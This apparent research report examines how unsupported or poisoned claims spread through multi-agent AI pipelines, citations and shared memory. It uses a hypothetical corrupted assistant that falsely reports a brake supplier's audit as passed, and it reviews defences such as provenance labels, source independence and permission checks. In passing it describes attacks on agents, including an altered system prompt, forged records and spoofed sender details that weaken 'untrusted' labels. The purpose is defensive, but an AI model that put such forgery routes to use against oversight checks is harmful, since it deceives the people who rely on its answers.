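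Hirsch and colleagues then traced errors in the finished reports to the agents that had introduced them. In AI-Q, the agent that assembled the report introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors. About 70 per cent of that agent's errors concerned citations, so it had often kept a supported claim but lost the link to its source. Citations supported only 58.7 per cent of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's reports and 28.5 per cent in MS-Agent's. The figure was 7.1 per cent for the third system, which ran on a smaller model.

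The analyst's memo is the same kind of document, since it combines several answers into a short comparison of three suppliers. An AI system asked to write it might well have dropped the sources too.

Two simple changes to what AI-Q's final agent was given raised the share of properly supported sentences on a larger set of 50 questions. Telling the agent not to use uncited information raised the share from 64.5 to 69.6 per cent. Giving it excerpts from the original documents instead of another agent's notes raised the share to 69.7 per cent. The statistical uncertainty is about as large as these gains, so they may be partly due to chance. Still, passing on the original wording seems a sensible precaution, because a reader can check a quotation against its source more easily than a paraphrase.

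### Five agents and an unsupported claim

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested what happens when agents pass on a label with a claim. They used FEVER, a dataset for testing fact-checking systems, and chose claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim passed through five agents in a row. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but none received new evidence to verify the claim.

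In the unlabelled chains, each agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the labelled chains, each agent received a structured record containing the claim, its support status, its source, any evidence and its history along the chain, and had to return a record with the same kinds of fields. Cao and Dou used five small open-weight models. They ran chains for each model in which it took all five turns, and a mixed chain that used all five models in a fixed order. An automatic classifier compared each version of a claim with the original.

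| Chain | Labels | Equivalent to the original after one agent | Equivalent after five agents | Contradicted the original after five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | No | 74.73% | 62.67% | 11.37% |
| Single model | Yes | 98.07% | 96.95% | 1.57% |
| Mixed | No | 93.53% | 31.33% | 20.67% |
| Mixed | Yes | 100.00% | 95.73% | 2.07% |

After five agents, the share of equivalent claims was about 34 percentage points higher with the labelled format than without it in the single-model chains, and 64 points higher in the mixed chain. The experiment does not show that labels matter most when a company combines different models, because the single-model figures are averages over five models, while the mixed chain was tested in only one order. Much of the decline in the unlabelled mixed chain came at the fourth agent, a Mistral model, where the share of equivalent claims fell from 79.27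 to 41.60 per cent. A different order might have given a different result.

If a false claim such as "the supplier passed its audit" entered a labelled chain, it would very probably reach the purchasing agent unchanged rather than be rejected. In the mixed chain without labels, about a fifth of the final versions contradicted the original claim. If the original claim were false, some of those contradictions could be true, if only by accident.

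Labels would help the manufacturer because the claim would arrive with a note that nothing supported it, and without invented details. An invented inspection date, for example, could make the false result more convincing. In the mixed chain, after five agents, unsupported additions made up an average of 59 per cent of the pieces of information in each unlabelled output, compared with 2.9 per cent in each labelled one. But Cao and Dou measured only how the text changed, not whether any agent believed the claim or acted on it.

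The format may also account for much of the effect. An agent that has to fill in a field for the claim can copy it, while an agent that has to write a summary is likely to rephrase it. In the mixed chain, the first three labelled agents returned text whose average distance in meaning from the original was 0.000, which suggests they copied it almost word for word. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same form and leave the source and support fields blank for one group.

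The agents also did not always preserve the labels. The Mistral model returned the complete record in only 64.60 per cent of its outputs. The next model did so in 99.93 per cent, but Cao and Dou scored each agent against the record it had just received, so this figure does not show that the original label passed through every agent intact.

### A record marked "unchecked"

Bronder tested more directly what a model does with a labelled claim. In three studies from August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had to either give the colour code of an invented item (amber, orchid or sable) or abstain. In most trials, something in the conversation assigned the item a false code, and the model had no way to detect that it was false.

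In the first study, the model adopted the false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a record that looked like a database lookup result, and in 15 of 24 when the record was marked "unchecked". The marked record also added nine other fields, including a notice that retrieval is not verification, so even this heavy labelling did not reduce the number of false answers.

The label may have made the model slightly less likely to accept any record, whether true or false. Across all trials, the model accepted 25 of 36 unmarked records and 18 of 36 marked ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The label seems to have done more harm when the record was true. In those trials, the model gave the correct code 11 of 12 times with an unmarked record and 3 of 12 times with a marked one. But true and false records looked alike to the model, so the label could not have made it less likely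 to accept only the true ones.

The other two studies tested whether a claim gains authority by appearing to come from a lookup. In the second, the model adopted a false code from a lookup record in 7 of 24 trials, but never adopted one that appeared only in an earlier statement by the assistant. Bronder had also seen this gap in the first study. But the rate for the lookup record had halved in four days, which is another reason to give little weight to the difference between 14 and 15.

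In the third study, the model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it came from a lookup record and in all 60 when it came from ordinary text in the same message. Bronder had predicted that the lookup record would also have more influence than the text. The instructions named both records in advance and told the model to inspect them, which may have been enough to make it use either one. A purchasing agent told to consult supplier memos might similarly give a memo as much weight as an entry in the audit register.

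In the separate run where the model had a reliable checking tool, it adopted none of the 96 false codes and gave the correct code in all 48 trials where the record was true. This was not a controlled comparison of the tool with the label, because the tool was always right, the model could use it without penalty, and the prompt invited it to do so. A tool would plausibly help more, though, because the model can use it to check a claim that a label only gives it reason to doubt.

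The task was also very narrow, with one model, invented items and a handful of permitted answers. The model may have treated it as an exercise in repeating whatever code it found. Bronder points out that the model could have adopted the false code because it was following the task competently, so the result does not show that it was gullible. An agent told that it was buying brake parts might respond differently to the same label.

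### Citations that nobody opens

Unlike Bronder's model, people can usually click on a citation, but they seldom do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For part of the group, the citations were random web addresses taken from other participants' questions.

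Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.77 per cent) by holding the mouse over the number to see the web address, and even fewer may have read the source. When they did check a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

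In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. People trusted answers more and were more willing to share them when the answers included reference links, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The two experiments gave different results on whether bad citations work as well as good ones, perhaps because a random link is often obviously off the subject, while an invented one can look right until somebody clicks on it.

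If the attacker had corrupted only the assistant's system prompt, the citation in its false answer would still lead to the inspector's genuine report. The citation could make the false answer more persuasive if most readers treat the link itself as reassurance.

Bad citations are common even without an attacker. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 per cent of cited web addresses were invented. It also cites a separate benchmark in which 78 to 94 per cent of citations supported their claims, depending on the system.

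Some evidence also favours citations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones, though junk or broken links might have the opposite effect, according to the paper. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that people in this line of research who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, but still relied on some wrong ones. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from opening the source, and whether citations help or harm depends on how many people do so.

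Even on popular chatbots, people open few of the references they are shown. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that ChatGPT's users engaged with references more than users of the other systems tested, but they hovered over only about 22 per cent of them and clicked about 12 per cent. People were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

A low rate of checking may still be useful in an organisation. If ten employees read the same cited answer and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of opening the source, at least one will open it about 65 per cent of the time. But the others benefit only if whoever checks reports what they found.

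### Which labels help people doubt the right claim?

Companies could add a general warning to everything their assistant writes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research relevant to assistants that organisations provide, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial it describes, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice as readily as students who did not see it.

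Sources and visible inconsistencies worked better, probably because they made errors easier to find. Explaining where a particular AI system tends to fail also looked promising. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it and relying on it, and note that most studies measure only reliance. Few of the studies took place in real organisations, so it is hard to predict how employees would respond to a label on a memo.

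Marking uncertain passages can make readers more cautious, but perhaps about more than those passages. Li and Aral found that colouring text according to the AI's confidence lowered trust, even when the colours also showed where its confidence was high. An explanation written by the AI can instead make readers too trusting. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people relied on an AI's answer more when it came with such an explanation than when they had only the source document, and were worse at detecting its errors. A label that included the assistant's account of why the supplier passed could therefore be worse than a link to the report alone.

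Labels that only disclose AI authorship also lower trust. Li and Aral's participants trusted the same information less when it came from AI search than from ordinary search. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found in a representative survey of UK adults that an AI label made text seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Because the label shows who wrote a text, not whether it is true, it would make readers doubt a correct audit result as well as a false one.

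Employees also have a reason to leave the label off, because readers may trust them less if they disclose AI use. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not people had already suspected it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), many readers took heavy use of AI as a sign of laziness, especially when the writer disclosed that AI had produced half the text or more.

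If the analyst expected that reaction from her manager, she might present the audit result as her own finding. Software could add the label automatically, but she could still retype the sentence without it. She might accept a label reading "result from the assistant, report not yet opened" more readily than "AI-generated", because it identifies a small task that anyone can finish. Once she has opened the report, she can replace the label with a page reference. Nobody appears to have compared these two wordings in a workplace.

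### Making software act on the label

A company can have its software act on the label instead of relying on readers to notice it. The purchasing system could block any order for safety parts that didn't include the number of a passed audit in the inspector's own register. The analyst's memo would not satisfy this rule, however confidently she had written it, so the purchasing agent could not order the parts even if it treated the false result as true.

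Labels can be forged. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) found that a strong "untrusted" label made AI agents less likely to go along with malicious requests, but that false sender details weakened this effect. Software can check a signature without judging whether the sender's details look convincing, but anyone who steals the key can sign a false record.

Limits on what an agent may do can contain the damage even after somebody has misled it. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) replaced a reviewing agent with a compromised one, and a separate permission check still stopped every unsafe action. An ordinary permission check would not have stopped the brake order, though, because the company allows its purchasing agent to place routine orders. The check has to cover the evidence for an order as well as its type.

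Such a rule is only as reliable as the record it depends on. If the attacker had forged an entry in the inspector's register, the software would approve the order, and a reference to the register would make the approval look sound. Requiring two references might not solve this, since both could trace back to the same forged entry. The references would at least show which orders depended on that entry if the company later needed to undo them.

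The company also has to decide how its software should treat claims that arrive without a label. If it treated them as checked, a false claim could pass as checked once someone removed its label or an agent accidentally dropped it in a summary. Treating them as unchecked is safer, but most of a company's existing documents have no labels, and holding every order that depends on them could stop purchasing. A reasonable compromise would be to require a confirmed source only where a false claim could do serious damage, as with brakes, and to let the agent order stationery based on an unlabelled memo.

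## When does a second source count as confirmation?

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its news is true. The extra copies are useless because any mistake in one would be in all of them. A company that requires two sources for every safety claim can make the same error if both sources repeat the same original. This may be harder to spot, since a memo and a slide look less alike than two copies of a newspaper.

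### Followers who would agree anyway

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a person who knows little about a subject should choose between experts who disagree. A view does not always become more credible because more people hold it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing that a thousand followers share it. Similarly, a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if all four accepted it uncritically.

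Goldman states the point in terms of probability. A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Let H be the claim that the brake supplier passed its audit, A the assistant's answer that it passed, and M the analyst's memo repeating that answer. Then:

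odds after both = starting odds × P(A | H)/P(A | not H) × P(M | A and H)/P(M | A and not H)

The last fraction is what the memo adds. If the analyst always repeats the assistant's answers, it is 1/1, and the memo adds nothing. She need not be so faithful for this to hold. If she repeats 80 per cent of the assistant's answers, whether they are true or false, the fraction is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Her memo is further evidence only if she is more likely to repeat a true answer than a false one:

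P(M | A and H) > P(M | A and not H)

If she opens the inspector's report for half of her memos and corrects every false answer she checks, she repeats all of the true answers and half of the false ones, so her memo doubles the odds that an answer is true. If she opened the report only one time in ten, roughly the rate at which people checked citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, her memo would multiply the odds by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If somebody had forged the report, opening it would not help her, and her memo would again leave the odds unchanged.

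Goldman describes two ways a second believer can satisfy the condition. She can reach the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or she can start from the other person's reasons, look for objections he had not considered, and agree only after answering them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts' opinions are independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third party. Pollock's assumption would be especially poor in a company where everybody consults one assistant.

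### Is copied agreement ever worth anything?

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) accepts that going by how many experts hold a view is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. He argues that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and defends this practice with qualifications.

Jennifer Lackey goes further and argues that dependence seldom makes an opinion worthless. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain her distinction between complete dependence, where a belief rests on a single source, and partial dependence, where it also rests on something else. Two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion both depend on the book, but each also uses her own expertise to judge it. A novice therefore has more reason to believe the conclusion after hearing from both experts than from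 only one.

Lackey also thinks it matters how a person relies on someone else. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates this with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth gives another, which Chad copies. If Chad did some checking before he copied, his agreement adds support. It also adds a little if he only considered whether Beth was good at logic, because his choice is then evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, Lackey agrees that his answer adds nothing.

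A buyer at the manufacturer might rely on the assistant because he has checked dozens of its answers against the source documents. He is like the Chad who considered Beth's ability. His reliance is some evidence that the assistant is usually accurate, but hardly any evidence that nobody corrupted it last night. This kind of agreement is therefore weakest as confirmation when the concern is poisoning.

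Barnett accepts many of Lackey's observations but defends a version of the principle she rejects. He argues that a second opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the first. He imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, each 90 per cent reliable. Dawn uses the bird's head movements and judges it to be female. Millions of other people use its strut and judge it to be male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. The millions of judgments count as only one opinion because they rely on the same method, even though nobody copied anyone or was careless. Similarly, the agreement of a thousand copies of one AI model reading the same document is worth little more than one copy's answer.

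### Counting one answer three times

Counting dependent reports as separate evidence can make a false claim very hard to overturn. Suppose the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, and the supplier was equally likely beforehand to have passed or failed. If the assistant says the supplier passed, the odds that it did are 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. Colleagues then repeat that answer in a memo, a summary and a slide without checking it, so the odds should stay at 19 to 1. But a purchasing agent that treated the three documents as separate sources would calculate odds of 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859 to 1.

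Now someone looks up the supplier in the inspector's register and finds a failed audit. Clerks sometimes record results under the wrong company, so suppose this finding favours a failure by 9 to 1.

| | Odds of a pass, counting the answer once | Odds of a pass, counting it three times |
|---|---|---|
| Before the register check | 19 to 1 | 6,859 to 1 |
| After the register check | about 2 to 1 | about 762 to 1 |
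| Chance that the supplier failed | 32% | 0.13% |

An agent that counted correctly would see a roughly one-in-three chance of faulty brakes and should hold the order. An agent that counted the same source three times would treat the register entry as a clerk's mistake and buy the parts. Two independent findings as strong as the register entry should make a failure more likely than a pass, but the agent that miscounted would need five.

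### Do AI models discount copies?

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether language models make this mistake with news reports. Copies are common in news. In a sample of 200,000 English articles, the researchers' software linked 18.9 per cent to a near-copy from another outlet. Usually the outlets used the same news agency, had the same owner or licensed the same material.

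The people, news outlets and 80 false claims in the main experiment were all invented, so no model could know the answers. Each model read one or more reports of a claim and judged whether it was true. Some prompts also contained a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

| Model | False claims accepted after one report | After three reprints | After three reprints with the one-source note | After three differently worded reports |
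|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Reprints made the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, much more likely to accept the false claims, and the note made no significant difference to either. Part of the effect came from the variety of outlets. When all three reprints came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62 per cent. This is discouraging for the manufacturer because the memo, summary and slide would probably have different authors.

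Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no false claims when it saw the note, but it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. After a single report with no note, it had accepted 64 per cent of the false claims and about as many true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning against the claim, when the note only meant that the three reports should count as one. When Metales and colleagues let it answer "unsure", it sensibly gave that answer for every claim with the note. A company that labels claims by origin should therefore let its agents say they do not know.

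Another approach is to remove the copies before they reach the model. In a simulated stream of news, giving the model one report from each group of detected copies cut its acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Acceptance of truths fell by an average of at most 4.2 points. Ordinary text comparison detected none of the copies that a language model had reworded, so the researchers added a test of how many names and figures in a report were new. When they used this test on real articles with inserted claims, phi4's acceptance of reworded lies fell from 67 to 14 per cent.

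The same test recognised only 17 per cent of the cases in which journalists had reworked a common source. An analyst who puts the assistant's answer into a comparison of three suppliers adds many new names and figures, so software would probably misclassify her memo as original reporting. The filter also failed to detect when two outlets agreed on a lie without copying each other.

In the simulation, a rule requiring two sources for each claim accepted 57 per cent of the copied lies and only half of the truths. The copy detector caught 92 per cent of copies, but each lie had ten copies, so the chance of missing at least one was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent. One missed copy was enough to count as a second source. The rule also rejected every truth that only one source had reported.

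### When counting once discards evidence

Telling a model to count each source only once works when the reports are exact copies, but reports from one source are not always copies. For example, three technicians from the same laboratory may each test a different brake pad. They could share a badly calibrated machine, yet each test still provides some new information.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured the remedy's drawbacks. They gave models yes-or-no problems with two sources, each of which produced three reports. Each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source, from 0, where the reports' errors were independent, to 1, where the reports were always right or wrong together. They could then calculate the correct probability for each problem and compare it with the model's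 answer.

The table applies their results to three agreeing reports from one source, starting from even odds. The second column shows how many independent reports would provide as much evidence as those three.

| Correlation between reports | Worth of three agreeing reports | Correct probability | Probability if counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 65% |
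| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 65% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly all of the 2,976 problems without any help. When Shao and colleagues told them to use only the earliest report from each source, they always did, and their answers became less accurate at every level of correlation below 1. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount, and the same instruction made its answers worse at correlations of 0 and 0.3 but better at 0.6 and 1. A gentler instruction, that copies add nothing but different reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models, though it helped Haiku less than the strict rule did at high correlations.

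These prompts stated how reliable and how correlated the reports were, which a company would rarely know. With those numbers, Opus and Sol each matched the exact answer in all 998 problems. In a follow-up that described the correlation only in words, Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. Shao and colleagues recommend testing the instruction on a model using cases with known answers, and adopting it only if that model's answers improve.

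For brake parts, overcounting is the more dangerous mistake. An agent that mistakes three copies of one report for three separate tests may buy faulty brakes. If it undervalues three genuine tests, it may hold the order until somebody looks into it. When nobody knows how the reports are related, counting them as one is a reasonable default for safety claims, even though it wastes some evidence.

### How much are nine AI opinions worth?

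A standard formula gives the approximate worth of *k* reports whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

independent reports = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The formula is derived by comparing how much averaging reduces error in correlated and independent reports. If each report's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely errors vary, the average of *k* reports with correlation ρ has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average of *n* independent reports has variance σ²/n. Setting these equal and solving for *n* gives the formula. It is exact for numerical estimates with equally variable errors but only approximate for yes-or-no reports. For three reports with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 1.88, while the exact figure in the problems above was 1.70.

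As the number of reports *k* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.4, three reports count as 1.7 independent ones, ten count as 2.2, and the total never exceeds 2.5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. In one test, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the questions, and its best member alone was right on 71.8 per cent. In two further tests, the best member beat the panel.

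All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences. But question difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

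Using different models seems to reduce shared errors somewhat without eliminating them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Errors had an average correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training. Kohli also cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that models agreed on wrong answers 60 per cent of the time on some tests.

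A model is also a poor checker of another model that tends to make the same errors. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on 12 models and found that a model accepts a wrong answer more readily if it was already inclined to give that answer. In their example, the correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, but a faulty calculator returns 137. A model that tends to make the same mistake is more likely to accept that result. So if two models tend to misread the same phrase in an audit report, one will probably approve the other's mistake.

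A model may also detect an error and fail to act on it. In one set of logic problems, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer invalid still used it 93 to 100 per cent of the time. This is another reason to have software, rather than the purchasing agent, hold the order when a check fails.

These correlations describe mistakes that models make on their own. A forged document creates a much stronger dependence, because even models that never share such mistakes will all report a pass if they read the same convincing forgery. Further checks of the same material have limited benefit. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that agents still accepted more than half of the rumours tested after a majority vote or a further review of the same evidence.

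### Which claims should enter shared memory?

Agents that share a memory store are especially likely to count one source as several, because an agent can read a claim there, restate it and save it again as if it were new. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for deciding which claims to admit to the memory. Teams of six agents worked for six rounds, and another agent then answered questions using only the shared memory. When the memory held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the answering agent repeated the claim 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

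The table shows how some of the rules performed with teams of two different models.

| Rule for admitting a claim | Qwen3.5: false claims admitted | Qwen3.5: true claims admitted | Claude Opus 5: false claims admitted | Claude Opus 5: true claims admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of cited sources | 100% | 96% | 67% | 53% |
| Approval by an AI judge | 100% | 100% | 47% | 44% |
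| Two separate sources after merging near-copies | 31% | 13% | 25% | 11% |
| Recent, authoritative source and no contradiction | 16% | 48% | 12% | 35% |

Requiring two separate sources kept out most false claims but an even larger share of true ones. This is probably because many true claims had only one origin, and a second agent's report often restated the first. Li and colleagues found that deduplication, which removes repeated entries, mostly merged new false claims with false claims already in the memory, so it did not make the memory more accurate.

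The rule based on authoritative sources worked best, with the answering agent giving false answers 6 to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 47 per cent under the other rules that let it answer reasonably often. But the rule relied on a field stating each claim's source type, and it did well largely where the invented scenarios supplied an authoritative source. Under this rule, the agent gave no correct answers in scenarios that required agents to combine a background fact with later information. The rule could also accept a reworded falsehood if somebody had labelled its source authoritative. Of the rules a company could actually use, none reliably rejected all three types of copy: verbatim, reworded, and reworded with a false claim to authority.

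A two-source rule works badly for audit results, because only the inspector carried out the audit and every honest record of the result leads back to that one person. If the company required two independent audits before storing a result, it would store almost none, even of the true ones. It would do better to store a result once somebody has checked it against the inspector's own record, and to include a link to that record.

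### What makes a check independent?

A check is independent of the assistant if it could still give the right answer when the assistant is wrong. This depends on what has gone wrong, so a check that works very well against one fault may be useless against another.

| Check on the supplier's audit result | Would it expose a corrupted system prompt? | Would it expose a forged report in the company's files? | Would it expose the inspector's own mistake? |
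|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the assistant again | No | No | No |
| Ask a different AI model that searches the same files | Usually | No | No |
| Open the report in the company's files | Yes | Only if the forgery is poor | Rarely |
| Look up the result in the inspector's own register | Yes | Yes | No |
| Have another laboratory test the brake parts | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A second source should get its data from a different origin than the first. Another AI model that reads the same documents catches misreadings and faulty instructions but not forgeries. It may miss even those errors once the analyst's memo is in the files, because it could retrieve the memo and rely on it. A register that the inspector maintains on a separate system is a better source, unless it copies its data from the company's database every night.

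The check also should not fail for the same reasons as the assistant's answer. If one administrator can edit the system prompt, the stored reports and the copy of the register, an intruder with that administrator's password can make all three agree. The company can look for such overlaps in advance by listing who can change each record and which systems feed into it. This is a better way to judge independence than counting the documents that mention a pass.

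Finally, the person or agent doing the check needs access to the original record. Bronder's checking tool protected Claude Opus 5 from every false code, but that tool was always right. A tool that searched the company's memos would have confirmed the false audit result. An employee who phones the inspector should use a number from the inspector's own website, because a forged report may carry a forged number. She should also ask for the result before mentioning the assistant's answer. An inspector who hears "We have you down as a pass" may just agree, which would add no more evidence than another copy of the memo.

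## How can a false answer be withdrawn once it has spread?

Suppose an employee phones the inspector and learns that the brake supplier failed its audit. Engineers find that somebody altered the assistant's system prompt, and they restore the original within the hour. But the false claim that the supplier passed is still in the analyst's memo, and the purchasing agent's order is still on its way. The repaired assistant may repeat the claim, because the memo is one of the documents it searches. Yan and colleagues saw something similar when agents kept citing a lying witness who had already left the discussion.

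To withdraw the answer, the company has to find everything that depends on it and decide which parts are still valid. Scientific journals face the same problem when they retract a paper by announcing that readers should no longer rely on it.

### Papers that outlive their retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. On average, the papers received 12.9 citations before the year of their retraction and 6.2 after it. Hsiao and Schneider also found 13,252 passages in open-access articles that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of these, or 5.4 per cent, acknowledged the retraction.

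Retraction can reduce citations, but it often doesn't stop them. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study in which 240 of 250 papers received fewer citations after retraction than in an equal period before it. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a review of 887 papers, found that about 70 per cent were still cited after retraction and about 30 per cent were cited more often than before. The second figure overstates the problem because publishers retracted many of these papers soon after publication, leaving little time for earlier citations.

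Authors are more likely to mention a notorious retraction. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (Suelzer, Deal and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,153 works that cited the 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Most cited it critically, but 142 of the 502 citing works from 2011 to 2018 did not mention the retraction, according to figures that Hsiao and Schneider compiled. A false audit result for one supplier would not become that well known.

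A retracted paper can also mislead people who never see it. A 2005 clinical trial reported that omega-3 fatty acids reduced inflammation in people with a chronic lung disease, and the journal retracted it in 2008 because one of its authors had falsified data. Hsiao and Schneider summarise a case study which found that five of the 112 later works citing the trial mentioned the retraction. The study's researchers then took 35 works that had described the trial's methods or results without mentioning the retraction, and looked at 161 publications that cited them. Of these publications, 23 appeared to rely on the false findings without citing the trial itself. Eighteen of the 23 had got the findings from a single review article, much as the factory manager got the audit result from the memo.

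Some of these authors might have noticed the retraction if it had been easier to find. In January 2020, a search for the trial's title on ScienceDirect, a large publisher's website, listed the paper first and the retraction notice 82nd.

Withdrawing a source does not always overturn the conclusions that drew on it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 847 systematic reviews that had included data from retracted trials. When they recalculated 3,902 pooled results without those trials, the direction of the effect changed in 8.4 per cent and statistical significance changed in 16.0 per cent. Results based on fewer studies were more likely to change. Discarding every result that had used a retracted trial would therefore have removed many sound ones, but keeping them all would have been dangerous because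 157 guideline documents had used evidence from reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted.

Language models are poor at recognising retracted work unaided. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82 to 88 per cent of them as not retracted, but raised only 28 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles. The models could not look anything up, and Thelwall concludes that they need to check online. A company's assistant likewise needs a current list of withdrawn claims, because it cannot tell from the memo's wording that the audit result is false.

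### Why people keep using a corrected claim

People may go on using a false claim even when they know it has been corrected. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions. Many still blamed the paint and gas, including people who remembered the correction. The false detail had less influence when the reports gave another cause, such as arson.

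In 2010, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang found that warning people about this effect beforehand also reduced it. Combining the warning with an alternative explanation reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

The manufacturer's staff should therefore be told more than "please disregard the earlier answer". Telling them that the supplier failed because the inspector found faults in its brake parts would probably work better. The effect may be weaker for an audit result than for the paint and gas, which were the only explanation given for an event. Corrections can work, since they reversed the false beliefs in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues.

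### Truth maintenance

Databases do not have this psychological problem, but a program can update one only if it knows which claims depend on which. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a way to keep track of this in *A Truth Maintenance System*. In outline, it works like this:

1. Store each claim with its reasons. A reason lists the other claims it depends on, and a claim can have several alternative reasons.
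2. Accept a claim if at least one of its reasons is complete, meaning that everything listed in it is accepted. Some claims, such as an entry in the inspector's register, are starting points that need no further reason.
3. When somebody withdraws a claim, suspend everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly.
4. Restore any suspended claim that still has a complete reason among the accepted claims. Repeat this until there is nothing left to restore.
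5. Mark the remaining claims as unsupported, but keep them and their reasons in case new evidence supports them later.

The table applies these steps to the supplier. In the last column, the supplier has since fixed its faults and passed an audit by a second inspector, and the company has recorded that audit as another reason for the memo's claim.

| Claim or decision | Reasons on record | With no second audit | With a second audit |
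|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's first answer: the supplier passed | The assistant was working properly that day | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
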